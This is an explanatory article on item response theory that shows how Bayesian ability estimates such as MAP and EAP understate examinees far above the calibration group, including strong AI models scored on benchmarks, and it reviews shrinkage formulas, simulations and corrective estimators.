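# Why Bayesian ability scores understate examinees far above the group a test was calibrated on

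## How a prior pulls a strong examinee's score toward the group mean

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer from the ability of whoever answers and the properties of the question. Questions are called items, and whoever answers them is called an examinee, whether a schoolchild, a job applicant or a language model. Testing programmes such as the Graduate Record Examination rely on IRT, and researchers now also use it to score AI models on benchmarks. Its main practical attraction is that examinees who answered different items can still receive scores on one scale.

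Many IRT scores combine the examinee's answers with a prior, a distribution of ability that the scorer assumes before looking at the answers. The prior usually describes the group that first tried out the items. Including it tends to make scores more accurate for examinees who resemble that group, but it makes scores too low for examinees far above it, by an amount that a short formula predicts fairly well. Statisticians call this pull toward the group mean shrinkage. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service and one of the founders of IRT, warned in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory* (1984) that such a score depends partly on the group in which the examinee is included, so a weak group can lower a strong examinee's score. The same arithmetic applies when evaluators place a new AI model on a scale built from weaker ones.

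### The item curve and the zero of the scale

In the two-parameter logistic model, an examinee of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which an examinee succeeds half the time. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. When a = 1, an examinee succeeds 73% of the time if their ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 98% if it is four units above. The curve flattens at the top, so a strong examinee and a very strong one do almost equally well on an easy item.

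An answer carries little information about ability where the curve is flat. In this model, the information from one item is a²P(1 − P), and the information from a whole test is the sum over its items. For an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) lists 0.56 units of information at ability 1, 0.34 at ability 2 and 0.11 at ability 3. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate, defined below, is one divided by the square root of the test's total information.

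The item parameters a and b are not known in advance, so a program estimates them from the answers of a group of examinees (the calibration population). This step is called calibration. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the answers cannot determine where zero lies. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that the scale has no intrinsic origin or unit and that the analyst must impose both.

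The usual way to fix the ability scale's zero and unit is to assume that ability in the calibration population is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), which extends the two-parameter model to response times, does this, then holds the item parameters at their estimates and scores each respondent separately. A program that Baker describes instead puts zero at the average difficulty of the items. Under the normal convention, zero is the average ability in the calibration population, and the distribution that fixed the scale is also the obvious candidate for a new examinee's prior.

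### Maximum likelihood, MAP and EAP

The likelihood of an examinee's answers at a given ability is the product of P for every right answer and 1 − P for every wrong one, with each P read from that item's curve at that ability. The maximum likelihood (ML) estimate, which uses no prior, is the ability at which the likelihood peaks.

Baker works through a test of three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The examinee gets the easiest and hardest items right and misses the middle one. Maximum likelihood (ML) estimation starts from a guess of 1.0, compares the examinee's answers with the probabilities of a correct answer at that ability, adjusts the guess, and repeats. After three rounds it settles at 0.32, with a standard error of 1.23, which is very large, as expected with only three items. ML is also known to fail when an examinee answers every item correctly,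 because the likelihood keeps rising with ability and the estimate is infinite.

Bayesian scoring multiplies the likelihood by the prior to get the posterior distribution. Two common estimates reduce the posterior to one number. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the posterior's peak, the most probable ability, and the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is its mean. Bock and Mislevy's *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment* credits both names to R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin and stresses that both estimates stay finite when every answer is correct. This is an advantage on an adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the answers so far and so needs a usable estimate after the first answer.

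With a standard normal prior, the MAP estimate from Baker's three answers is 0.13, compared with an ML estimate of 0.32. Three items carry so little information that the prior gets more weight than the answers.

MAP and EAP shrink scores by slightly different amounts. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compares them in a simulation on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the top fifth of simulated examinees, the average error was −0.036 for EAP, −0.019 for MAP and about zero for ML. In the bottom fifth, it was +0.053 for EAP and +0.047 for MAP, so both estimators understated high ability and overstated low ability.

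### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the test is long enough that the likelihood looks like a normal curve, centred on the ML estimate with variance 1/I, where I is the information. Let the prior be normal with mean μ and variance σ². The product of two normal curves is another normal curve, and its centre is a weighted average of the two centres. Each weight is the inverse of a variance:

estimate = (I × ML estimate + (1/σ²) × μ) / (I + 1/σ²)

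Multiplying top and bottom by σ² gives a tidier form:

estimate = ρ × ML estimate + (1 − ρ) × μ, with ρ = Iσ² / (1 + Iσ²)

A normal curve peaks at its mean, so MAP and EAP coincide under this approximation. The factor ρ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in ML estimates that reflects true differences between examinees. True differences contribute σ² and noise contributes 1/I, so this share is σ² / (σ² + 1/I), which equals ρ. For a standard normal prior, Bock and Mislevy give reliability as 1 minus the posterior variance.

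We can check this with Baker's examinee. The information was 0.66, so ρ is 0.66/1.66, or 0.40. Multiplying the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.32 by 0.40 gives 0.13, which matches the MAP estimate given earlier, even though the test has only three items.

If the ML estimate is right on average, the expected error of the Bayesian score follows at once:

bias ≈ −(1 − ρ)(θ − μ)

How far the expected score falls below an examinee's true ability depends on how noisy the test is and how far the examinee is above the prior's mean. With a standard normal prior, a true ability of 4 and an ML standard error of 0.5, I = 4 and ρ = 0.8, so the expected score is 3.2, which is 0.8 too low. On a test of the same precision, the expected score would be only 0.2 too low for an examinee at 1 and would be correct for an examinee at 0. In a standard normal population, about one person in 32,000 is at 4 or above,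 which is one reason makers of ordinary tests seldom worry about such cases.

Lord derived a similar formula to the weighted average for IRT itself. The bias of the MAP estimate is approximately the bias of the ML estimate minus θ/I. The two formulas agree when the test information I is large, but Lord's correction is too large when I is small. For the examinee at 4, it gives a loss of 1.0, while the weighted average gives 0.8. The ML estimate is also biased. In Lord's calculations for an SAT Verbal test, its bias was smaller than that of the MAP estimate and in the opposite direction.

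The weighted average itself is older than IRT. Truman Kelley's regressed score, from classical test theory, estimates a person's true score as

ρ × observed score + (1 − ρ) × group mean

As Brennan (2012) explains in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, everyone gets the group mean when reliability is zero and keeps their observed score when it is one. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024), an economics paper that uses school data, approximates posterior mean scores with Kelley's formula because they shrink a student's ML score toward the population mean roughly in proportion to its noise.

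Kelley's formula leaves everyone's rank unchanged if all scores shrink toward the same mean by the same factor, ρ. This makes the effect easy to overlook, but an examinee whose observed score rises by one unit gains only ρ units in the estimated score.

A longer test should reduce the prior's pull, since information adds up over items. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) tested this by simulation, with item difficulties scattered around 0 and 100,000 replications for each examinee. On the longer tests, the average MAP and EAP estimates for examinees at −2 and 2 were essentially equal to the true values, although the prior's mean was 0. But such a test still has a fair number of items hard enough to be informative about an examinee at 2. It would have fewer for an examinee far above 2, so the added length would do less to offset the prior.

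### Why easy items make the pull worse

The normal approximation assumes that information is constant. In the logistic model, information depends on ability and falls toward zero as an examinee's ability rises far above the difficulty of the items.

A worked case shows how much this matters. Take 40 items, all with discrimination 1 and all with the same difficulty, and a prior with mean 0 and variance σ². The MAP estimate is the ability at which the slope of the log posterior is zero. For these items the condition is that the number of correct answers, minus 40P at the estimated ability, equals the estimate divided by σ². Replace the actual number of correct answers with the number one would expect from the examinee's true ability, and the equation becomes

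40 × (P(θ_true) − P(θ)) = θ/σ²

The left side is the examinee's surplus, the number of correct answers beyond those expected at the estimate θ. ML requires a surplus of zero and so returns the true ability. With a standard normal prior, σ² = 1 and MAP requires a surplus equal to the estimate, so a MAP estimate of 3 requires three more correct answers than an examinee at 3 would normally give.

| Item difficulty | True ability | Expected correct answers (of 40) | Information at true ability | MAP estimate |
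|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 29.2 | 7.9 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 3.37 |
| 0 | 3 | 38.1 | 1.8 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.3 | 0.7 | 2.45 |

(Luck in the individual answers shifts the average estimates by a few hundredths, which the table ignores.)

When an examinee's true ability rises from 3 to 4, the estimate rises by 0.68 on the harder test but only 0.275 on the easier one. The examinee gets about six more answers right on the harder test and about 1.2 more on the easier one, and 1.2 answers are too little evidence to raise the estimate much. The estimate also has an upper limit on each test, because no examinee can do better than a perfect paper, which gives a MAP estimate of 4.15 on the harder test and 2.65 on the easier one.

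The logistic case is not "worse" in every sense, because the simple formula errs in both directions. For the examinee at 4 on the easier test, information at the true ability is 0.7, so ρ is 0.41 and the formula predicts a score of 1.66. The actual MAP estimate is 2.45, which is still too low, but less so than the formula predicts. As the estimate moves down toward the items' difficulty, information increases and keeps the estimate from falling further.

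The gain is more wrong. Differentiating the equation above shows that a small rise in true ability moves the MAP estimate by

I(θ_true) / (I(θ) + 1/σ²)

for each unit of the rise. The numerator is the information at the true ability, where the items are much too easy. The denominator contains the information at the lower, estimated ability, where the items suit the examinee better. The ratio is therefore smaller than the reliability at either point. At a true ability of 4 on the easier test it is 0.18, so further progress by this examinee would be nearly invisible.

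The standard error does not reflect this pull toward the mean. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which scores AI models by MAP with a standard normal prior, calculates the standard error in the usual way, by adding 1/σ² to the information at the estimate and taking the inverse square root of the sum. On the easier test, the examinee with a true ability of 4 gets an estimate of 2.45 with a standard error of 0.51, so the estimate is about three standard errors too low. The formula counts the prior as if it were evidence about this examinee, and it uses the items' information at the estimated ability rather than the true one.

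Lengthening the test also doesn't help much if the added items are equally easy. A reliability of 0.95 at ability 4 requires 19 units of information. The test could reach that with 76 items of difficulty 4, which contribute 0.25 each, but it would need about 1,080 items of difficulty 0, which contribute less than 0.02 each.

### Ceilings and wrong item parameters

A strong examinee can score low for reasons other than shrinkage. The item pool may run out of hard items, or the item parameters may be wrong, and each problem needs a different fix.

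A test's ceiling comes from its items, so only harder items can fix it. An examinee at 4 who takes the 40 items of difficulty 0 has a 48% chance of answering all of them correctly. Removing the prior would not fix this examinee's score, because the ML estimate is infinite when every answer is correct. The 2.45 in the table therefore has two causes. The items are too easy to separate a good examinee from an outstanding one, and the prior then determines where the score lands. Rescoring with a different prior is a simple way to detect the problem, because the score changes more when the answers do less to determine it. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the score of the examinee at 4 from 2.45 to 3.23 on the easier test and from 3.37 to 3.79 on the harder one.

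Wrong item parameters, or miscalibration, bias ability estimates even without a prior. Suppose the 40 harder items have a true difficulty of 2 but were calibrated at 1.5. Every examinee's ML estimate is then half a unit too low, and adding more items with the same error doesn't reduce the bias. An error in discrimination is harder to distinguish from the effect of a prior. If the true discrimination is 1 but the calibration recorded 1.25, examinees at 3 and 4 get ML estimates of 2.8 and 3.6. The gap between them shrinks to 0.8, exactly as it would under a prior with a reliability of 0.8. Errors in the opposite direction would make the strong examinee's estimate too high.

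Both problems are more likely when the calibration group is weak. Few of its members solve the hard items, so there is little evidence about those items. Baker notes that if no one in the group solves an item, the program cannot estimate its difficulty and has to drop it. The dropped items are the ones needed to measure a stronger examinee.

A prior on item difficulties can also lower a strong examinee's score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* follows default settings that put a standard normal prior on both item difficulties and abilities. When data are sparse, the difficulty prior pulls the estimated difficulty of a very hard item down toward zero. A strong examinee then gets too little credit for solving that item, even if the scoring step uses maximum likelihood. Lord was comfortable with priors on discriminations but considered shrinkage of difficulties and abilities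 more serious.

A more fundamental miscalibration occurs when the item parameters fit the calibration population but not the new examinee. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lists invariance across groups among the conditions an analyst must establish rather than assume. If a new kind of examinee finds different items hard, no prior will place it correctly on the old scale.

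### Best on average, wrong for an outsider

Statisticians defend shrinkage with the theorem that, of all estimators, the posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error over all examinees. Lord adds that this holds provided the prior is the appropriate one. Bock and Mislevy state the theorem and also note that the estimator is biased at every ability except the population mean.

The two statements fit together once one writes out the error at a given ability. Under the normal approximation, the mean squared error of the shrunken score is

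ρ²/I + (1 − ρ)²(θ − μ)²

The first term is noise, which shrinkage reduces, and the second is squared bias. With I = 4 and a standard normal prior, they sum to 0.16 + 0.04θ², while the ML estimate has an error of 0.25 at every ability. Averaged over the whole population, the shrunken score's error is 0.20. The shrunken score has a smaller error than ML for everyone within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, which is 87% of the population, and a larger error for the rest. At ability 4 its error is 0.80, more than three times that of ML. People that far out are so rare that their larger errors barely affect the average.

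A more reliable test does not move the break-even point very far. The point lies σ√((1 + ρ)/ρ) from the mean, so it stays more than 1.41 standard deviations away even as the reliability ρ approaches 1. Higher reliability does reduce the loss beyond that point.

For a member of the population, the pull is reasonable even at the extremes. Among all members whose ML estimate on this test is 4, the average true ability is 3.2, because people at 3 who had a lucky day far outnumber people at 5 who had a bad one. This reasoning holds only if nothing known beforehand sets the examinee apart from the other members. If the scorer already knows that the examinee comes from a different population, those lucky people at 3 are irrelevant, and the expected shortfall of 0.8 is an error.

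The right group to use for the prior is often unclear. Brennan objects that an examinee has, in theory, as many regressed scores as there are subgroups to which he or she belongs. For example, suppose an examinee's answers give an ML estimate of 4 with a standard error of 0.5. With a prior based on a population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same answers give a score of 3.2. With a stronger population, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, they give 3.8. With a population with mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.5, they give 2.0. The last case illustrates Lord's remark that regression is most severe when the group is homogeneous. A strong examinee's score therefore drops most when the group is both weak and homogeneous.

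Some mismatch is tolerable, though. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020) examines a test of people's functional abilities. The test's EAP scores were shrunk most in the tails, where few calibration subjects fall, yet on held-out data they generally predicted answers better than scores from a method with weaker shrinkage. The paper's explanation is that the general population differs from the calibration population, and the prior guards against the instability this causes. That is compatible with the arithmetic above, where the reduction in noise outweighs the bias for a newcomer one standard deviation from the prior's mean, but not for one four standard deviations away.

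Lord also questioned whether squared error on the ability scale is the right thing to minimise. Lord argued that, for most practical purposes, large differences at the extremes matter much less than small differences in the middle, and that test makers would include more very easy and very hard items if the extremes mattered. This is a fair description of a school or admissions test, but not of a test meant to show how far the best examinee has moved.

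Bock and Mislevy say the bias needs no correction when scores are used to rank people, provided that the competitors share one prior and the test measures them with equal precision. Two job applicants with abilities of 3 and 4 who meet both conditions will usually be ranked correctly, but the difference between their scores will still understate how much better the second one is.

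## The 1982 simulations of adaptive testing with a standard normal prior

The two conditions for ranking people by shrunken scores come from a 1982 paper about computerized tests. Bock and Mislevy wanted to use the small computers of the time to rescore an examinee after every answer, and they recommended the EAP estimate largely because it took little computation. They also simulated thousands of adaptive tests to see how far the estimate is from true ability at each ability level.

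### Scoring on a grid of abilities

The EAP estimate is the mean of a continuous curve, so calculating it exactly requires an integral with no simple solution. Bock and Mislevy replace the integral with a sum over a fixed grid of abilities, called quadrature points. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the points, for example 21 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3. Give each point X a weight W(X) proportional to the height of the prior there, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
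2. For every item in the pool, calculate the probability of a correct answer at each point in advance and store it.
3. After each answer, add the logarithm of the probability of that answer to a running total at each point. Exponentiating the total gives the likelihood, L(X).
4. Take the weighted mean and the weighted variance:

EAP = Σ X L(X) W(X) / Σ L(X) W(X)

PSD² = Σ (X − EAP)² L(X) W(X) / Σ L(X) W(X)

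PSD stands for posterior standard deviation, which serves as the standard error of the score. (Bock and Mislevy also make a small adjustment to the variance for the spacing of the points.)

A coarse grid of seven points is enough to show the prior's effect. Suppose an examinee correctly answers three items with discrimination 1 and difficulties 0, 1 and 2.

| Ability point | Prior weight | Likelihood of three correct answers | Share of the posterior |
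|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.000 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.016 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.613 | 0.054 |

The answers are nearly twice as probable at ability 3 as at ability 2, but the prior gives ability 3 only about a twelfth of the weight it gives ability 2. The expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is 1.31. Adding a fourth answer would only require multiplying each likelihood by one more stored probability.

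ML and MAP estimation, by contrast, search for a peak by repeated approximation. The grid method doesn't need a formula for the item curve, since the stored probabilities could be read from a curve drawn by hand through observed success rates. The prior doesn't have to be normal either, as any set of weights will do.

### Owen's sequential method

Owen's earlier Bayesian method avoided the integral differently. *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing* (1969) starts from a normal prior and derives explicit expressions for the posterior mean and variance after an answer. Jensema's *Bayesian Tailored Testing and the Influence of Item Bank Characteristics* describes how a testing program uses them. The program begins with mean 0 and variance 1. It picks the item expected to leave the smallest posterior variance, updates the mean and variance after the answer, and repeats these two steps until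 the variance falls to a preset limit.

Owen's shortcut treats the current posterior as a normal curve in each round, which it isn't. Bock and Mislevy call this assumption "patently false" and add that Owen's score, unlike theirs, depends on the order in which the items enter the calculation. In *Bayesian item-selection criteria for adaptive testing*, van der Linden explains that the approximation was needed to limit computation and that modern computers have made it unnecessary.

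### What the simulations found

Bock and Mislevy first illustrate their method with one simulated examinee at ability −0.5, who answers 20 items resembling a vocabulary test from the US military's aptitude battery. By the end, the posterior standard deviation (PSD) is about 0.25, and the posterior almost coincides with the likelihood. This examinee could hardly have shown much shrinkage, because a PSD of 0.25 means a reliability of 0.94, and at that reliability the prior moves a score at −0.5 by about 0.03.

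In the first of two sets of larger simulations, Bock and Mislevy ran 500 sessions for each combination of two item models and three stopping rules. One was the two-parameter model, and the other added a 0.2 chance of guessing correctly. A session stopped when the posterior standard deviation fell to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. With guessing, about half the sessions reached 0.3 within 24 items and 95% within 30, and the longest took 38. Reaching 0.2 took many more items.

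The second set measured bias. Bock and Mislevy simulated 100 sessions at each ability from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.2, again for each of the three stopping rules, and compared the average estimate with the true ability. For the two stricter rules, the averages lay close to a straight line with a slope equal to the reliability, out to about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This is what the shrinkage formula predicts. With a standard normal prior, 1 minus the reliability is simply PSD², so the expected loss is PSD² times the true ability:

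| PSD at which the test stops | Reliability | Loss at ability 1 | Loss at ability 2 | Loss at ability 3 | Loss at ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

These losses come from the formula, and the last column lies beyond the abilities that Bock and Mislevy simulated.

Bock and Mislevy describe the bias more favourably, as negligible for 95% of the population and at most about 0.1 standard deviations when reliability is 0.9 or above. This seems inconsistent with their own regression line. The middle 95% of a normal population extends to about 2 standard deviations from the mean, where a slope of 0.9 implies a loss of 0.2. A loss of 0.1 would fit an examinee at 1 standard deviation, or one at 2 under the strictest stopping rule. They also write in their summary that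 the bias is about the same as that of a regressed score with equal reliability, which again gives 0.2. The larger figure is therefore safer to use. They do acknowledge that the bias becomes appreciable at more extreme abilities.

The simulated conditions also favored strong examinees. After each answer, the program set the next item's difficulty to the most informative value for the current estimate, so hard items never ran out. All items had a discrimination of 1, and the program used the exact item parameters. A real item pool would have understated the ability of an examinee at 3 by more.

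### Starting at the mean and stopping short

Every simulated session began with an ability estimate of 0. Bock and Mislevy warn that this can add to the bias at the extremes, because the estimates approach the true value from the side nearer 0 and may still fall short of it when the test reaches its error criterion. A strong examinee spends the first part of the test on items that are too easy, and the test ends once the posterior is narrow enough, even if the estimate is still rising.

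Owen's method makes the effect easy to calculate. Jensema considers an unlimited bank of items with discrimination 1 and no guessing, where each item's difficulty can equal the current estimate exactly. (Owen's method uses a cumulative normal item curve, which is steeper than the logistic curve at the same discrimination.) The standard error falls to 0.3 after 17 or 18 items. If the examinee answers every item correctly, Owen's updates raise the estimate from 0 to 0.56 after the first item, 1.81 after the fifth, 2.58 after the tenth and 3.29 after the eighteenth, when the test stops.

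So 3.29 is the highest possible score on this test, even though the bank contains items of every difficulty. An examinee with an ability of 6 would answer all 18 items correctly about 99% of the time and score 3.29, and so would an examinee with an ability of 10.

The normal approximation is part of the problem. In Owen's updates, a correct answer to an item at the current estimate reduces the variance as much as a wrong one would, but a long run of correct answers does little to limit how high the examinee's ability could be. Scoring the same 18 answers with the exact posterior gives an estimate of about 3.8 and a PSD of just over 0.4, so a test with the same stopping rule would continue with harder items. Bock and Mislevy's method has this advantage over Owen's if its grid extends far enough.

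The 1982 simulations don't separate the effect of the starting value from ordinary shrinkage. Since the average estimates stayed near the line that shrinkage alone predicts, the starting value probably added little to the understatement within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. If an examinee is known to be strong, starting with harder items would raise the estimate in fewer items without changing the prior.

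### The edge of the grid

An EAP score is a weighted average of the grid points, so it cannot exceed the highest one. Bock and Mislevy used points between −3 and 3 in the paper and suggested perhaps 80 points between −4 and 4 for real populations. They said the finer grid was for precision at small PSDs. The position of the last point matters little for a typical examinee, but it acts as a second prior by assigning zero probability to any ability beyond it.

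The examinee from the previous section has an ML estimate of 4 with a standard error of 0.5. The standard normal prior lowers the score to 3.2, with a PSD of 0.45. Using a grid of 21 points ending at 3 lowers the score further, to 2.80, and the PSD to about 0.25. The score has become less accurate while its reported error has nearly halved. A test that stops once the PSD falls to 0.4 would end here, although the full posterior hasn't yet met that criterion.

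A grid ending at 4, with points 0.1 apart, gives this examinee 3.17, which is close enough to 3.2. The error is larger for examinees with higher ML estimates. An examinee with an ML estimate of 6 and the same standard error should score 4.8 after ordinary shrinkage, but the grid gives 3.86. The two examinees differ by 2 in their ML estimates, by 1.6 after ordinary shrinkage and by only 0.69 on the grid.

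The grid probably also affected the 1982 results somewhat, because the simulated abilities extended to 3, where the grid ended. At a reliability of 0.91, shrinkage lowers the estimate for an examinee at 3 by 0.27, and a 21-point grid ending at 3 lowers it by roughly another 0.05.

Unlike shrinkage, this loss comes only from the numerical approximation. Extending the grid removes it without adding noise, though it requires storing a few more probabilities per item. For examinees far above the calibration population, it makes sense to check where the grid ends before looking for subtler explanations.

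### Dividing by the reliability

Bock and Mislevy note that dividing each score's deviation from the population mean by the reliability would remove most of the bias. On a test with a reliability of 0.91, an examinee with a true ability of 4 has an expected score of 3.64, and dividing that by 0.91 gives 4. They advise against doing this routinely because it would raise the mean squared error over the whole population.

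Under the normal approximation, dividing the EAP estimate by the reliability ρ gives the ML estimate. Averaged over the population, the ML estimate's squared error is 1/ρ times that of the EAP estimate. The correction therefore raises the average squared error by 19% on a test that stops at a PSD of 0.4, but by only 10% at 0.3 and 4% at 0.2. For an examinee at 4 on the test that stops at 0.3, it more than halves the expected squared error, from 0.21 to 0.10.

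Bock and Mislevy were thinking of personnel decisions about people drawn from the population, and their preference is reasonable for that purpose. They also favour EAP and MAP because every score could plausibly have arisen from the prior, so neither method produces outliers at the extremes. This is a real benefit, since ML can give wild values after an unlucky pattern of answers. But it also means that an examinee who truly is an outlier gets a score that is plausible under the prior and therefore not extreme enough.

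The correction works only if the reliability describes the test at the examinee's true ability. In the earlier example of 40 items with difficulty 0, the examinee at 4 had a MAP estimate of 2.45 with a reported standard error of 0.51. That implies a reliability of about 0.74, and dividing by it gives only 3.3. The correction also cannot undo the effect of a grid's upper limit. Dividing the score of 2.80 on the grid ending at 3 by the reliability that its small PSD implies gives just under 3.

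### When shrunken scores keep the right order

When a test uses the same prior for every candidate and measures them all with equal precision, any bias depends on ability in the same way for everyone, so the candidate with the higher expected score is the stronger one.

Precision can differ between candidates. For example, candidate A has an ability of 4, but A's session ends early, at a PSD of 0.4. Candidate B has an ability of 3.6 and continues until the PSD is 0.2.

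| Candidate | True ability | Reliability | Expected score | Score divided by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.84 | 3.36 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.6 | 0.96 | 3.46 | 3.6 |

B gets the higher score despite being less able. A would need an ability above 4.11 to outscore B, a lead of more than half a standard deviation. The same difference in precision hardly matters nearer the mean. If B's ability were 0.36, A would need only 0.41. Unequal precision therefore distorts comparisons most when both examinees are far above the group.

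Different priors can also reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose A's true ability is 4 and B's is 3.9, and both are measured with a reliability of 0.84. If the scorer uses a prior mean of 0 for A and 1 for B, A's expected score is 3.36 and B's is 3.44.

Bock and Mislevy met the condition of equal precision by stopping every session at the same PSD, which makes scores equally reliable for everyone who reaches it. A test with a fixed number of items measures some people more precisely than others. They expected sessions to end before reaching that PSD only occasionally, for lack of time or suitable items, and suggested correcting those scores for their different reliabilities.

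With a real item bank, however, tests are unlikely to end early equally often for all examinees. Jensema recommends spreading item difficulties uniformly, because without an item at the right level, the program must choose a less informative one. If the bank has few hard items, the strongest candidates are the most likely to exhaust them and finish with a large PSD. Their scores then shrink by a larger factor than those of the candidates just below them, so the ranking fails among the best candidates.

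## Estimators built to remove the pull, and what they cost

Dividing by the reliability corrects a Bayesian score after the test. Psychometricians have also changed the estimator, either by dropping the prior or by using one that pulls less on strong examinees. *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wang and Vispoel, 1998) compared ML, which uses no prior, with three Bayesian methods (Owen's method, EAP and MAP) on simulated adaptive tests. ML had less bias but larger standard errors and a higher root mean square error (RMSE), which combines bias and noise.

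ML was also less efficient. A standard normal prior contributes one unit of information, so a test that stops at a standard error of 0.3 needs 10.1 units from its items under Bayesian scoring and 11.1 under ML. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the examinee's ability, ML needs four more items.

The Bayesian methods' standard errors were also more accurate than those from maximum likelihood (ML), which were too small. But a Bayesian standard error still does not include the pull toward the mean.

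Wang and Vispoel greatly reduced the Bayesian bias by first sorting examinees into three broad ability groups and starting each group at a different point. This made little difference to ML estimates. Judging by the 1982 simulations, a better first item alone would probably not reduce the bias that much. The reduction is easier to understand if each group's starting value was also its prior mean. With a reliability of 0.91, a prior centred on 0 lowers the score of an examinee at 3 by 0.27, while one centred on 1.2 lowers it by only 0.16.

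### Who gains and who loses

An RMSE averaged over a whole group doesn't show how well the estimators work for its strongest members. Laurencelle and Germain (2011) break the errors down by ability in *Les estimateurs de capacité dans la théorie des réponses aux items*. They simulated fixed tests of 11, 31 and 101 items, with difficulties spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5 and an average discrimination of 1. They generated 10,000 sets of answers at each true ability level, over the same range. The table gives their average MAP estimates under a standard normal prior, and the average standard errors of MAP and of Warm's weighted likelihood, a nearly unbiased estimator explained below.

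| Items | MAP at ability 1 | MAP at ability 2 | MAP at ability 3 | Standard error, MAP | Standard error, Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 31 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 2.72 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Removing the bias roughly doubles the noise on the shortest test, with 11 items, which is not worth it for most examinees. MAP had a smaller RMSE than Warm's estimate for examinees within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean on that test, and within 1.6 on the longer ones. The break-even formula from the first section predicts 1.7 for the shortest test and 1.5 and 1.4 for the longer ones. But for an examinee 3 standard deviations above the mean on the shortest test, MAP's RMSE is about 1.5, while the standard error of Warm's estimate never exceeded 1.0 at any ability.

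Repeated testing increases the advantage of the unbiased estimators, because averaging the scores from four similar tests halves the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. The examinee at 3 would then have an RMSE of about 1.4 under MAP and 0.5 under Warm's method.

These tests included items of difficulty 3 and above. A test calibrated on a weak group would often lack such items, so the figures for ability 3 are closer to a best case than a typical one.

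### Maximum likelihood errs outward

ML estimates are biased upward for strong examinees, so subtracting the MAP estimate from the ML estimate overstates shrinkage.

ML overestimates this examinee's ability on average because the item curve flattens. On the earlier test of 40 items with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, an examinee with a true ability of 4 gives about 35 correct answers on average, which produces an ML estimate of 3.95. Three more correct answers raise the estimate to 4.94, but three fewer lower it only to 3.39. Because extra correct answers move the estimate further than missed ones do, the average estimate is 4.10, even leaving out perfect papers, for which ML is infinite.

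The average MAP estimate on this test is 3.38, so the gap between ML and MAP is about 0.71, while the true loss is only 0.62. The gap overstates the loss only modestly because the test is fairly long and the items are fairly hard. On short or easy tests, the ML estimate is a much worse benchmark. Laurencelle and Germain give the example of an examinee who misses one item out of 11 and receives an ML estimate of 3.98 and a MAP estimate of 1.76. Moving the prior's mean from 0 to 1 raises the MAP estimate to 2.27. The prior matters a great deal here, but the answers provide so little information that the ML estimate of 3.98 isn't reliable either.

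Simulations that discard perfect papers can hide ML's outward bias. For an examinee with an ability of 5 on the 40-item test, about 14% of papers are perfect, and the ML estimates from the rest average 4.98. ML looks almost unbiased here only because the luckiest results are missing.

Operational adaptive tests often use both approaches. As *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* describes, a program may use EAP for the first few items, when every answer may well be correct, and ML for the final score. The prior then influences which items a strong examinee sees, but it isn't used to compute the final score. An examinee who answers every item correctly still has to be scored another way.

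### Warm's weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm proposed an estimator in 1989 that removes most of ML's outward bias without assuming anything about the group. Ogasawara (2014), in *Estimation of Ability Using Pseudocounts in Item Response Theory*, places it beside ML and MAP in a common framework. In the two-parameter model, each estimate is the ability that solves

Σ a(u − P) + g(θ) = 0

Here u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is the examinee's surplus of correct answers, weighted by discrimination. ML sets g to zero. MAP with a standard normal prior uses g = −θ, so its pull toward zero grows in proportion to ability.

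Warm's term is g = J/(2I), where I is the test's information and J, in this model, is the slope of the information curve. Adding a small term g shifts the estimate by about g/I. For MAP, the shift is −θ/I, which is Lord's approximation for the bias that the prior adds. Lord's approximation for the bias of ML is −J/(2I²), which Warm's term cancels by shifting the estimate by +J/(2I²). The remaining errors shrink faster than these canceled terms as the test gets longer.

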